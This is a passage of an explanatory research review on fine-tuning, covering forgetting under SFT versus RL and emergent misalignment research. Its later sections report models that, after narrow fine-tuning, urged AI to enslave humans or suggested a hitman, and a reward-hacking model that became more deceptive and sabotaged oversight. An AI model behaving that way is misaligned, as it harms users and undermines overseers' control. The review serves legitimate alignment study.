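| Weights unchanged in bfloat16 | 8.1% | 51.6% | 77.2% |
| Rotation of leading singular vectors (one layer) | above 10° | about 1° | below 0.5° |
| Relative change in singular values | about 0.001 | about 0.0001 | about 0.00001 |
| Share of changed weights that were among the smallest 30% | 32% | 54% | 73% |

The SFT figures are hard to compare with the others because that run used a learning rate ten times higher and lasted about 5,400 steps, so it would have moved the weights further in any case. Comparing distillation with RL is more informative because both runs started from the same model and used the same learning rate. Distillation changed more of the stored weights in 299 steps than RL did in 1,023. A likely reason is that distillation provides a signal for every token, so its updates point in similar directions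 more often and cancel less.

Distillation also settled into a small set of directions early. About 20% of the way through training, Shen and colleagues took the 16 strongest input directions of each matrix's change so far and confined all further updates to them. Distillation kept improving as before, while SFT did worse under the same restriction. Using only a quarter of the tokens, or text written by an older version of the model, barely changed the update's stable rank. Mixing in enough of the RL signal did change it, so the number of strong directions seems to depend more on what the training rewards than on which text it uses. All of these runs used Qwen3 models. Sixteen directions may have been enough for distillation but not for SFT because SFT had to teach a pretrained model much more than distillation had to add to a finished one.

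## Why does supervised fine-tuning usually erase more than reinforcement learning?

A model that learns a new task often gets worse at things it could do before. When the loss is severe, researchers call it *catastrophic forgetting*, a problem that Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described in small networks in 1989. To measure it in a language model, researchers train on one task and test on others. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, compared SFT on answers from a larger model with RL on the model's own attempts. In their results, the gain is the rise in accuracy on the trained task and the drop is the average fall on other tasks, both in percentage points:

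| Model | Trained on | SFT gain | SFT drop | RL gain | RL drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
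| Qwen 2.5 7B | arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

A negative drop is a small improvement. SFT improved instruction following more than RL did, and this larger gain may explain some of its extra forgetting there. On the arithmetic puzzles, though, RL gained more than twice as much as SFT and lost nothing.

### How far a model moves

The main explanations use the *KL divergence*, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another:

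KL(p, q) = Σ p(i) ln( p(i) / q(i) )

The sum runs over the possible answers, and the result is in nats because the logarithm is natural. Swapping p and q changes the result. KL(new, old) weights each answer by how often the new model gives it, and KL(old, new) by how often the old model did.

Suppose the old model answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and B and C are both correct. The model could become correct every time by dropping A and keeping the old ratio between B and C, so that their probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25. KL(new, old) is 0.75 ln(0.75/0.3) + 0.25 ln(0.25/0.1), or 0.92 nats. A model that imitates a teacher who always says C is also correct every time, but its KL from the old model is ln(1/0.1), or 2.30 nats.

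KL(old, new) would be infinite in both cases, because neither new model ever answers A. If both still gave each unwanted answer 1% of the time, KL(old, new) would be 2.09 nats for reweighting and 3.25 for imitation. So reweighting is the smaller change in either direction of KL.

### RL's Razor

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that RL forgets less because it tends to find solutions close to the old model. They trained a Qwen chat model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. They also trained a robot-control model to pick up a can in simulation, and tested whether it could still open and close drawers. Because the result depends on settings such as the learning rate, they trained dozens of models with each method and compared the best trade-offs each could reach between learning the new task and preserving performance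 on old ones. RL improved performance on the new task with almost no change on the old ones, while SFT improved it only by worsening performance on the old ones, most sharply in mathematics. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) also reports little forgetting under RL and a lot under SFT, in robot models trained on a series of tasks.

Shenfeld and colleagues used a toy task to find out what predicts forgetting. They trained a small network to recognise both digits and items of clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone, counting any even label as correct for an even digit and any odd label as correct for an odd one. Many different sets of answers could therefore get a perfect score. KL(old, new), measured on the new task, predicted how much the network forgot about clothing with an R² of 0.96, where 1 is a perfect fit. KL(new, old) did nearly as well, at 0.93, while measures of how much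 the weights or activations had changed reached only 0.34 to 0.58. In the language models, the R² for KL(old, new) was 0.71.

They also gave the network SFT labels drawn from the reweighted probabilities, the equivalent of 0.75 and 0.25 in the example. SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than RL did. So in the toy task, forgetting depended on which solution the network reached, and RL's only advantage was that it usually reached a nearby one.

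The paper's best predictor of forgetting is KL(old, new), but its theorem is about KL(new, old). According to the theorem, RL with a right-or-wrong reward reaches the always-correct model with the lowest KL(new, old). The proof treats RL as repeatedly keeping only the model's correct answers and then fitting the model to them. It assumes that each fit is exact or nearly so, which isn't true of an ordinary gradient step. In the example, if the model has one adjustable score per answer, the first RL step raises B's score three times as much as C's, because the model gives B three times as often. With enough training the model would always answer B, which is 1.20 nats from the old model. That is still closer than always answering C, but not the closest solution.

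### Why a mode-seeking objective forgets less

Chen and colleagues compare the trained model with an ideal model rather than with the old one. SFT minimises KL(ideal, new), which heavily penalises the new model for missing any answer the ideal model gives. RL minimises KL(new, ideal), which penalises answers the ideal model would avoid but penalises omissions only lightly. RL is therefore *mode-seeking*: it can concentrate on one cluster of good answers and miss the rest. This would seem to make RL forget more than SFT.

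One experiment investigated this with bell curves. The ideal distribution had two humps, an old one for existing abilities and a new one for the new task. When the model had only a single hump, it started on the old one and had to abandon that position to learn the new task. By the time the model covered 90% of the new hump, RL had forgotten more than SFT, losing 0.70 of its overlap with the old hump compared with 0.64 for SFT.

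The result reversed when the model had two humps, one roughly at the old position and a spare one near the new position. RL moved the spare hump to the new position and left the other nearly unchanged. SFT stretched the spare hump and took probability from the old one, losing 0.12 of the overlap. Chen and colleagues think language models resemble this second case because they can already do many things. However, the simulation gives each hump its own adjustable numbers, while a network's abilities share weights, so it can't explain why changing one ability would leave the others unchanged.

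Their language-model results only partly support the account in *RL's Razor*. Across models, methods and tasks, the correlation between KL(old, new) and forgetting was 0.52. RL had the lowest divergence and the least forgetting, but among the SFT runs, a larger divergence did not reliably mean more forgetting.

A Llama model with 1 billion parameters lost 34.6 points on other tasks after SFT on general knowledge, compared with 0.3 after RL. The SFT used only correct answers that the model had written itself before training began. In principle this is the reweighting from the example, which should be a small change, but it moved the model about ten times as far from the original as RL did. The researchers had sampled five answers per question and trained on the correct ones twice, so the model may have learned those particular answers too closely.

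### What changes in the features

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, looked for the difference inside the models. They trained two Qwen models on the same 47,000 mathematics problems, once with SFT and once with RL, and then tested them on mathematics and other subjects. These are some of the scores, in percent:

| Model | Mathematics (MATH500) | CommonsenseQA | School science (ARC-Challenge) |
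|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 40.0 | 77.6 | 41.9 |
| after SFT | 69.2 | 30.1 | 37.0 |
| after RL | 71.4 | 76.1 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, before | 26.0 | 20.1 | 36.0 |
| after SFT | 68.4 | 19.6 | 34.4 |
| after RL | 77.0 | 50.5 | 39.3 |

The researchers trained one crosscoder on the original and SFT models and another on the original and RL models. Most features were shared in both cases. But SFT produced many features with a relative decoder norm above 0.8, some almost exclusive to the SFT model, and left others that only the original model used. RL produced few of either kind. Because separately trained crosscoders have different dictionaries, the researchers also trained a single crosscoder on all three models and divided each model's decoder norm for a feature by the total for the three. Again, many features belonged mainly to the SFT model and few to the RL model.

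To see when the features appeared, Shi and colleagues saved five checkpoints of each model during training and listed the 50 features most specific to the model at each one. Many of the same features stayed on the list from early on under SFT, while under RL the list changed almost completely between checkpoints until late in training. They interpret this turnover as gradual exploration, but it could also be noise, because if hardly any features are specific to the RL model, small errors can determine which 50 rank highest.

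Besides their objectives, the two methods differed in their training signals and learning rates. The SFT model imitated full solutions written by a larger Qwen model, while the RL model received feedback only on whether its final answers were right. The SFT learning rate was 50 times higher. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) found that SFT changed the weights much more than RL in every layer, and suggests that RL might erase more than SFT if its updates were larger. Step size is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since Shenfeld and colleagues still found one when they tried overlapping ranges of learning rates. When Chen and colleagues lowered the SFT learning rate, the model forgot less but no longer reached the same accuracy on the new task, even with more training.

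*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) compared circuits of attention heads in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on science questions. The RL model's circuit contained 68% of the heads in the original circuit, and the SFT model's contained 52%. The circuits were so large that random sets of heads of the same sizes would contain 51% and 46% of the original heads, respectively. The SFT figure is therefore barely above chance, which could mean that SFT reorganised the circuit or that the method for finding circuits is unreliable. The researchers also ran RL on the SFT model rather than on the original, so the two methods did not start from the same model.

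Rojas Nunez and colleagues found that the RL model forgot less even though its KL(old, new) was larger, which they present as evidence against relying on KL divergence. But they measured KL divergence on the old tasks, while the rule in *RL's Razor* is about KL divergence on the new task.

### Do a few features control the improvement?

Shi and colleagues also tried to find the features behind RL's gains outside mathematics. For each of five tests, they took the questions that the original model got wrong and the RL model got right, and looked for features that were more active in the RL model at the last token. In the 4-billion-parameter model, 50 features met their threshold on all five tests, compared with 16 in the larger model. Setting these features to zero made the smaller RL model fail 43.9% of the selected CommonsenseQA questions. Strengthening them in the original model let it answer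 36.0% of its selected questions correctly.

The choice of questions makes these figures hard to interpret. The RL model starts with every selected question right and the original model with every one wrong, so any disturbance can only lower the RL model's score or raise the original's. On PIQA, a later test with two options per question, switching a wrong answer always makes it right. The researchers report no comparison with randomly chosen features, which would show how much of the effect is specific to the features they chose.

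### On-policy data without RL

Much of RL's advantage may come from training on text that the current model writes. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this with two methods that separate the effect of the text's source from the effect of using wrong answers. One trained only on the model's own correct attempts, sampled afresh throughout training, and caused about as little forgetting as ordinary RL. The other compared correct and incorrect answers from outside sources, and caused about as much forgetting as SFT. Chen and colleagues found that SFT also caused little forgetting if the model wrote a new set of answers before each pass through the questions, which takes less compute than generating new text at every step.

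*Self-distillation* applies this idea where there are expert examples but no reward. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026), the same model acts as student and teacher. The student sees only the question and writes an answer. The teacher also has an expert's example in its prompt, and training moves the student's probability for each token towards the teacher's. On a tool-use task, the model was right 42% of the time without an example in its prompt and always right with one. The teacher's KL(new, old) from the original model was 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 nats for a model trained by SFT on the examples. When models learned three skills one after another, those trained by self-distillation kept the earlier skills, while those trained by SFT lost each skill when they started the next.

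In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), SFT on successful answers written by the same kind of self-teacher caused more forgetting than on-policy training did, so a teacher close to the model isn't enough by itself to limit forgetting. On-policy text isn't always enough either, as *iSDFT* (2026) cites work in which on-policy self-distillation increased forgetting.

In *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied the features of students that learned from a separate, stronger teacher. A crosscoder's shared strengths can't show how often each version of the student used a feature, so they put the same version into both of the crosscoder's student inputs, held the teacher's input fixed, and then repeated this with the other version. With three different teachers, distillation created no new features and passed on none of the teacher's own. For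 more than 98% of the frequently used features, how often the feature was active changed by less than 20%. With one teacher, a feature for "Wait" was active 35% less often, and one for "maybe" and "perhaps" was active 42% more often.

Yu and colleagues also trained a student with SFT on its teacher's solutions before distillation. This added no features either, although SFT did in the study by Shi and colleagues. One possible reason is that the teacher's text was closer to what the student would have written. Shi and colleagues also used an L1 penalty, which can make shared features look exclusive to one model, while Yu and colleagues used BatchTopK. So it is uncertain how many of the new features Shi and colleagues found after SFT were real.

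The SFT step changed how much the student used its existing features. Adding this change to the activations of a student that had skipped the step raised its accuracy on mathematics competitions from 18.6% to 21.3%, close to the 21.9% of a student that had taken it. Applying the same change to the wrong features didn't help. These tests covered only mathematics, so they don't measure forgetting.

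### Lost knowledge or a changed answer

A model can also fail an old test because it no longer answers in the expected way. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so guessing scores about 20%. Qwen3-4B scored 20.1% before training, and RL on mathematics raised this to 50.5%. Mathematics problems contain little about everyday life, so the model probably had the knowledge already but didn't use it in the test. A similar problem may explain part of the 47-point fall for Qwen2.5-7B after SFT, especially as its school science score fell by only five points. After SFT on arithmetic puzzles, the Llama model that Chen and colleagues tested went from winning 41.6% of comparisons on a chat benchmark to winning none. The training seems more likely to have put its replies in the wrong form than to have removed all its conversational ability.

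Shenfeld and colleagues recognised this problem and compared the models' activations on Wikipedia paragraphs, using a version of centred kernel alignment based only on each paragraph's nearest neighbours. Similarity to the original model was 0.94 after RL and 0.56 after SFT. SFT had therefore changed more than the format of the answers, although the changed representations may still contain the old knowledge.

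Retraining is a more direct test of whether a model has lost what it learned. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), accuracy on an old task fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps of training on a new one. Retraining on half of the old data also restored performance on the other half, so the model must still have had those facts.

In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found that a model can even recover forgotten facts without being retrained on them. They trained a transformer on biographies of invented people, then on new biographies. The new answers overlapped with those of only one group of the old biographies. Recall of the other group collapsed, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and then slowly declined.

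They explain this with a simplified model in which every fact's input vector has a part common to all facts and a part of its own. If α is the strength of the common part, each old fact's activation moves at a rate of roughly

−α × (average gradient over the new facts)

Fine-tuning on new facts shifts all the old facts together, towards the kind of answer the new facts need. This hides the old answers but keeps the differences between them. Because the network rescales activations to a fixed length, the shift also starts to obscure the new facts, so training reverses the shift once the model has learned them. The lasting loss comes from smaller changes to individual facts, which keep accumulating. In a pretrained language model, removing a single direction from each weight update brought back old facts. The shared shift resembles the constant shift that the Activation Difference Lens detects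 after narrow fine-tuning.

Imitating a style can also cause real mistakes. Suppose a model gives "4" and "four" a score of 1.0 each for an old question, and the wrong answers "5" and "five" 0.6 each. SFT on other questions, with a teacher who likes to write "five", might raise "five" by 0.5 and lower "5" by 0.5. The wrong answers still average 0.6, but "five" now scores 1.1, higher than either correct answer. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) proves that SFT can cause such errors even if every training answer is correct, while RL avoids them because its reward doesn't depend on style. The proof covers a simple linear classifier with no initial preference between styles, and it assumes that RL computes its gradient exactly. Real models do start with such preferences, and RL can strengthen them, as it did for B over C in the earlier example.

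### When RL forgets too

RL caused some forgetting in Chen and colleagues' experiments. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow instructions with REINFORCE, a simpler RL method, it lost 7.7 points on other tasks, more than the 5.6 points Qwen lost with SFT on the same task. They also cite earlier reports that RL from human feedback made models worse at other things. In their two-hump simulation, RL began to damage the old hump when they moved the new target further away. RL may therefore preserve old abilities mainly when the new task is close to what the model already does.

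A model can also lose abilities without its average accuracy falling. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) cites work in which RL favoured a model's most likely lines of reasoning and suppressed rare but useful ones. This fits Yue and colleagues' finding that RL-trained models can solve fewer problems than their base models when both get many attempts.

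## Why can training on one narrow task change behaviour everywhere?

Fine-tuning can also add behaviour that the training data never shows. In *emergent misalignment*, a model trained on one narrow kind of bad answer starts giving harmful or malicious answers on unrelated subjects. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe the original case in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no comment about it. The code in one answer copied a file and then let every user of the computer change it. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new requests, as expected. But some of its answers to ordinary questions called for AI to enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology, or suggested a hitman to a user who complained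 about a husband.

To measure the effect, the researchers asked the model eight open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A second model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The rate of misaligned answers was 0% before fine-tuning and 20% afterwards, and about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1. The rate depends heavily on the questions, though. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that it was only 6% for GPT-4o on a wider set of 48 questions.

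The most informative control used the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user openly asked for a vulnerability, for example to teach a class. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned, so flawed code alone is not enough to cause the effect. Betley and colleagues suggest that it depends on the intent the answers imply. Emergent misalignment also differs from a simple loss of safety training. Models fine-tuned to stop refusing harmful requests complied with them but showed no broad misalignment, while the insecure-code models usually still refused.

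The effect does not require prior chat training. A pretrained Qwen model fine-tuned on insecure code also became misaligned, though the evidence is less clear. The model answered every question with code, so the researchers had to put their questions inside a programming task, where an answer such as a pop-up reading "join my cult" could count as either insecure code or misalignment.

### The toxic persona

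In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They first showed that training on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance had the same effect as training on code. A model trained on bad car advice suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also caused the effect. A reward is a single number and contains much less information than a written example, so the researchers suspected that training was drawing on something already in the model.

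To find it, they used a sparse autoencoder trained on activations from GPT-4o's pretraining data. They ranked its 2.1 million features by how much each one's average activation on 44 test questions rose after fine-tuning. They then steered the model with each of the top 1,000 and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

The strongest of the ten features represented a "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it is active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers in the style of a comic villain, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed the behaviour. The rise in this feature alone separated all the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones. Several of the other nine features responded to sarcasm, including long passages of sarcastic bad advice.

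Wang and colleagues propose that pretraining teaches a model to portray many kinds of speaker. They suggest that fine-tuning on bad advice about one subject strengthens a speaker who gives bad advice, because this makes the training answers more likely, but that speaker also behaves badly on every other subject.

A search through 1,000 features might find a few that produce misalignment by chance. To test this, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), who studied four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, picked candidate features whose descriptions suggested traits such as jailbreaks, manipulation or sarcasm. In three of the models, they compared these candidates with random features whose activation had also risen. A candidate's highest misalignment rate averaged between 2.2% and 4.6%, compared with 0.2% or less for a random feature. Only a fifth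 of the candidates produced any misalignment, but one of them, a feature for harmful jailbreak personas in Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with 35% when that model was fine-tuned on bad advice.

Fine-tuning also weakens some features. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that reactivating the features that weakened most can make misaligned models behave well again. Vetter and colleagues found a similar effect in a Llama model trained on bad medical advice. Strengthening a feature for statements about being an assistant cut the model's misalignment rate from 22.9% to 1.7%.

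### Realignment with a few good examples

Wang and colleagues then trained their misaligned insecure-code model on good examples. After 35 steps, with four examples of secure code per step, the misalignment score was 0.1%. (The paper gives the number of examples as 120 in one place and 200 in another.) The same number of steps on good health advice reduced the score to 0.5%, even though the misalignment originally came from training on code.

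Afterwards, however, the model trained on health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Training on another subject may therefore stop the bad behaviour from spreading without undoing the narrow training that caused it.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, question how robust such results are. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Forty safe examples were enough to realign it, and the second round of risky advice then had no effect, as if the model had become immune. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the answers similar in length, the immunity disappeared and the model became misaligned again.

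The abstract makes the broader claim that rapid realignment itself largely disappears once length is controlled for. The experiments better support the narrower claim about immunity, since the model still realigned soon after the correction. Nadaf makes a similar objection and adds that the difference in length was in the safe answers Rao and colleagues generated, not in the datasets of the earlier studies. Even so, the finding is a good reason to match the length and format of good and bad examples in such experiments.

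Rao and colleagues also failed to replicate the sharp internal transition between aligned and misaligned states that Turner and colleagues had reported when a LoRA update had only one direction. They looked for it by comparing the weights five steps before and after each point in training. They found a spike near step 200, but it didn't coincide with a change in behaviour, and later rounds of training showed many peaks and troughs whether the model was getting better or worse.

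### Cheating on real programming tasks

Most of these experiments use artificial datasets in which every answer is bad. A more realistic source of bad examples is *reward hacking*, where a model in reinforcement learning gets a high score by cheating, for instance by exploiting a faulty test. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) as a case where this kind of training led to emergent misalignment. The Anthropic study used environments from the company's own model training, so the effect can also arise from data that researchers didn't design to produce it.

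OpenAI's result was milder. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding problems, it scored 0% on their main misalignment test but became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. Its toxic persona feature also became more active. So a model can do well on the eight or 44 standard questions even when a change has spread beyond the training task. How far the change spreads probably depends on training details that differ between the two studies.

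### Inferring an author

Nadaf contrasts two explanations for why a model trained to write bad code learns to behave badly in general, instead of learning only to write bad code. On the *inference* account, training examples are evidence about who is writing. The model uses its representation of the author on every subject, so a change to that representation affects its behaviour everywhere. On the *accumulation* account, the weight changes that help with the narrow task happen to affect other behaviour too, as when overlapping inputs interfere with each other.

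A calculation shows why the inference account fits the educational control. Suppose 1% of possible authors are malicious and leave a flaw in half of their programs, while other authors leave one in 1% of theirs. By Bayes' rule, one flawed program raises the probability that the author is malicious from 1% to 34%, and a second raises it to 96%. If the user asked for the flaw, both kinds of author would supply it, so the probability would stay at 1%. Gradient descent doesn't do this calculation, but pretraining on text by many authors could give a model representations that respond similarly.

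A related hypothesis, from Costa and Vicente's *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, is that fine-tuning damages the model's ability to tell characters apart and portray them consistently. If so, the misaligned answers would come from a loss of control over personas, not from a switch to a particular bad one.

### Why the broad lesson may be easier to learn

*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can learn only the narrow lesson. It can, but only when the loss includes an extra KL-divergence term that penalises changes in behaviour. The representation of the general solution reached a lower loss than that of the narrow one, held up better under perturbation, and had more influence on the model's predictions for pretraining text.

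A toy unit with two inputs shows how a broad solution can be easier to reach. The first input represents what all questions have in common and the second represents medical content, so a medical question is (2, 1) and any other question is (2, 0). The output represents bad advice, and training raises it from 0 to 1 on medical questions. Both weights start at zero, and gradient descent changes them in proportion to the inputs, so they end at 0.4 and 0.2. The output is then 1 on medical questions and 0.8 on all others. Weights of 0 and 1 would fit the medical questions equally well and give 0 on the others, but they are more than twice as far from the starting point. Gradient descent reaches them only if something penalises bad advice on other questions, as the KL term does.

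This account explains why training favours the general solution, but not why one is available. The persona account could explain that, since using an existing representation of a bad speaker would be an easy way to lower the loss.

### Similarity to the training data

Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation, and that the base model's activations predict where it will appear. They ran the base model on the training prompts and averaged the activations, then measured how far the activations for each of 822 test prompts lay from that average. After fine-tuning, they scored the model's answers to the test prompts for "evilness".

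Prompts closer to the training data got worse answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and the evilness of the answer averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that the closest prompts always got the worst answers. The base models' answers showed almost no such pattern. The correlation is for averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, at the layer where it was strongest, so predictions for individual prompts would be less reliable. In the three advice datasets, though not in insecure code, the closer prompts were also more open-ended, which is a confound because open-ended prompts leave more room for a harmful answer.

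Format also affects how much misalignment appears. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, without changing the content, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. Betley and colleagues had already noticed that their insecure-code model gave more misaligned answers when asked to format them as Python code.

Li and colleagues see this as evidence against an evil persona. A model prompted to be evil should be evil everywhere, and on average its evilness was unrelated to distance. But this varied widely between models. In Olmo 3.1, evilness correlated with distance about as strongly in the prompted model (−0.66) as in the fine-tuned one (−0.65), while in Gemma 3 the prompted model showed the reverse relation. A persona could also be easier to trigger on prompts that resemble the training data. Similarity to that data may therefore explain where the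 bad behaviour appears, while a persona may explain what kind of behaviour it is.

### A subspace found before training

Most studies find a misalignment direction in a model that is already misaligned, so the direction might be a product of the training that misaligned it. Nadaf extracted one before any such training, from the chat model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The model wrote an answer under a neutral prompt. Nadaf then ran that answer through the model twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the same speaker as careful. Because the answer was identical both times, the difference in activations reflected how the prompts described the speaker.

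For each of four domains (code, medicine, finance and extreme sports), Nadaf collected many such differences and kept the four directions that captured most of them. The resulting subspaces, one per domain, shared 51% of their content on average, compared with 0.08% for random subspaces of the same size. About 82% of the shared part lay outside a similar subspace for writing style.

The next experiment removed this subspace while the model was training on bad advice. At each chosen layer, every forward pass replaced the activation h with

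h_new = h − P h

where P is the projection onto the subspace. The optimiser therefore worked with a model that could not use those directions. Nadaf also did the opposite, adding the persona direction to the original model without any fine-tuning, and tried removing the subspace from the weight gradients instead of the activations:

| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
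| Remove subspace from activations during training | 0.0% | 27.7% with ordinary training, 27.5% with a random subspace removed |
| Add persona direction to the original model, highest usable strength | 45.4% | no misalignment with a random vector |
| Remove subspace from weight gradients during training | 26.6% | 26.7% without the filter |

The last row seems surprising, because the filter stopped the trained matrices from changing along the persona directions. Those matrices may have learned to write to some other direction, which the unchanged weights of later layers then convert into the persona. The gradient experiment also trained fewer kinds of matrix than the activation experiment, so where Nadaf applied the projection is not the only difference between them.

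The subspace matters more for learning the behaviour than for expressing it. Removing it from a model that was already misaligned eliminated only 36% of the misaligned answers. Three attempts to edit the behaviour out of the weights after training also failed. After one of them, adding the usual small amount of the persona direction brought the behaviour back.

### What the projection also removed

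The narrow skill disappeared along with the broad misalignment. The model's score for giving bad advice in its training domain fell from 0.902 to 0.000. Nadaf points out that this score comes from the same alignment ratings as the main result, so anything that makes all answers look aligned will lower it. Even so, the projection may have removed the model's ability to portray any bad character, rather than a specific tendency to become misaligned, and no experiment distinguished between the two.

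All of these results come from one model of one size, trained with LoRA. The model had already been through chat training, so the results can't show whether the subspace comes from pretraining.

The evidence for inferred intent is weaker than that from the projection. Nadaf measured how much the first training step would raise the probability of misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Insecure code raised it more than the same code with an educational purpose, but the difference was only about 7% of the total effect, and a first step on harmless chat raised it more than either. After full training, models trained on the educational version gave misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for models trained on the version without that purpose. The control result that defines emergent misalignment therefore did not reproduce in this model.

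Nadaf also tested a prediction on which the two accounts differ. If training data is evidence about an author, the same amount of bad data should have more effect when it covers several domains. Training on bad data from four domains did raise the log-probability of misaligned answers by more than merging four separately trained LoRA updates. But it also raised the log-probability of good answers, and merging raised the log-probability of misaligned answers relative to good ones by more. The rate of misaligned answers was higher with four-domain training than the single-domain average (27% against 15%), but the difference was not statistically reliable.

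### One mechanism or several?

Soligo and colleagues report that models trained on different bad datasets converge on the same direction for general misalignment. Li and colleagues found that this holds only for similar datasets. In Olmo 3.1, the directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, while those from medical advice and insecure code had −0.04. Removing the medical-advice direction from a model trained on that advice cut its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%.

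Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for shared components instead of shared directions. They fine-tuned three copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical, financial and sports advice. For each copy, they ranked 368 attention heads by how far the head's fine-tuned output moved the base model towards that copy's misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. The researchers then replaced the output of each copy's top five heads with the base model's:

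| Training data | Misaligned, unmodified | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The shared heads were also partly interchangeable between copies. Using a head's output from a different copy restored between 59% and 119% of the original effect on the model's preference for misaligned answers. This supports a partly shared mechanism, though the tests used only nine prompts and some misalignment remained in every copy. The result also doesn't show that insecure code uses the same heads, because all three datasets contain advice, the format in which Li and colleagues also found similar directions.

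The training method makes a difference too. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on the original insecure code. In repeated runs, LoRA at rank 32 gave 3.4% misaligned answers and full fine-tuning gave 0.3%. They also tried LoRA at several ranks and measured the cosine similarity between the average shift in activations and a misalignment persona direction:

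| Training method | Misaligned answers | Similarity of the shift to the persona direction |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 10.4% | 0.17 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 5.1% | 0.11 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 1.3% | 0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.3% | −0.10 |

Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank update has too little capacity to build a dedicated mechanism for insecure code, so it strengthens the existing persona as a shortcut, while full fine-tuning has enough capacity to do without the shortcut. Full fine-tuning on secure code also caused movement away from the persona, so this effect isn't specific to bad data.

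But full fine-tuning is not safe in general. The same model gave about 22% misaligned answers after full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, and Wang and colleagues got emergent misalignment in GPT-4o by training it on insecure code with what Drake and Eberstadt describe as full fine-tuning. In smaller Qwen models, even low-rank LoRA on insecure code had little effect. The differences don't track how openly harmful the training data is either, since extreme-sports advice was the most openly harmful but produced only 6.4% misaligned answers. Drake and Eberstadt think the outcome depends on how close the training task is to broad misalignment in the model's representations, combined with how much freedom the training method has. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that insecure code lay further from ordinary questions than the advice datasets did.

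### Steering during training

*Persona Vectors* (2025), by Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues, describes a method called *preventive steering* that can prevent such a change. A *persona vector* is the difference between a model's average activations under two contrasting system prompts, such as an evil one and a kind one. In preventive steering, the experimenter adds the evil vector to the model's activations while it trains on bad data. Suppose the model would fit the data best with an activation of 4 along this vector. If steering already supplies 4, the gradient doesn't push the weights in that direction, and when steering stops after training, the activation returns to about 0.

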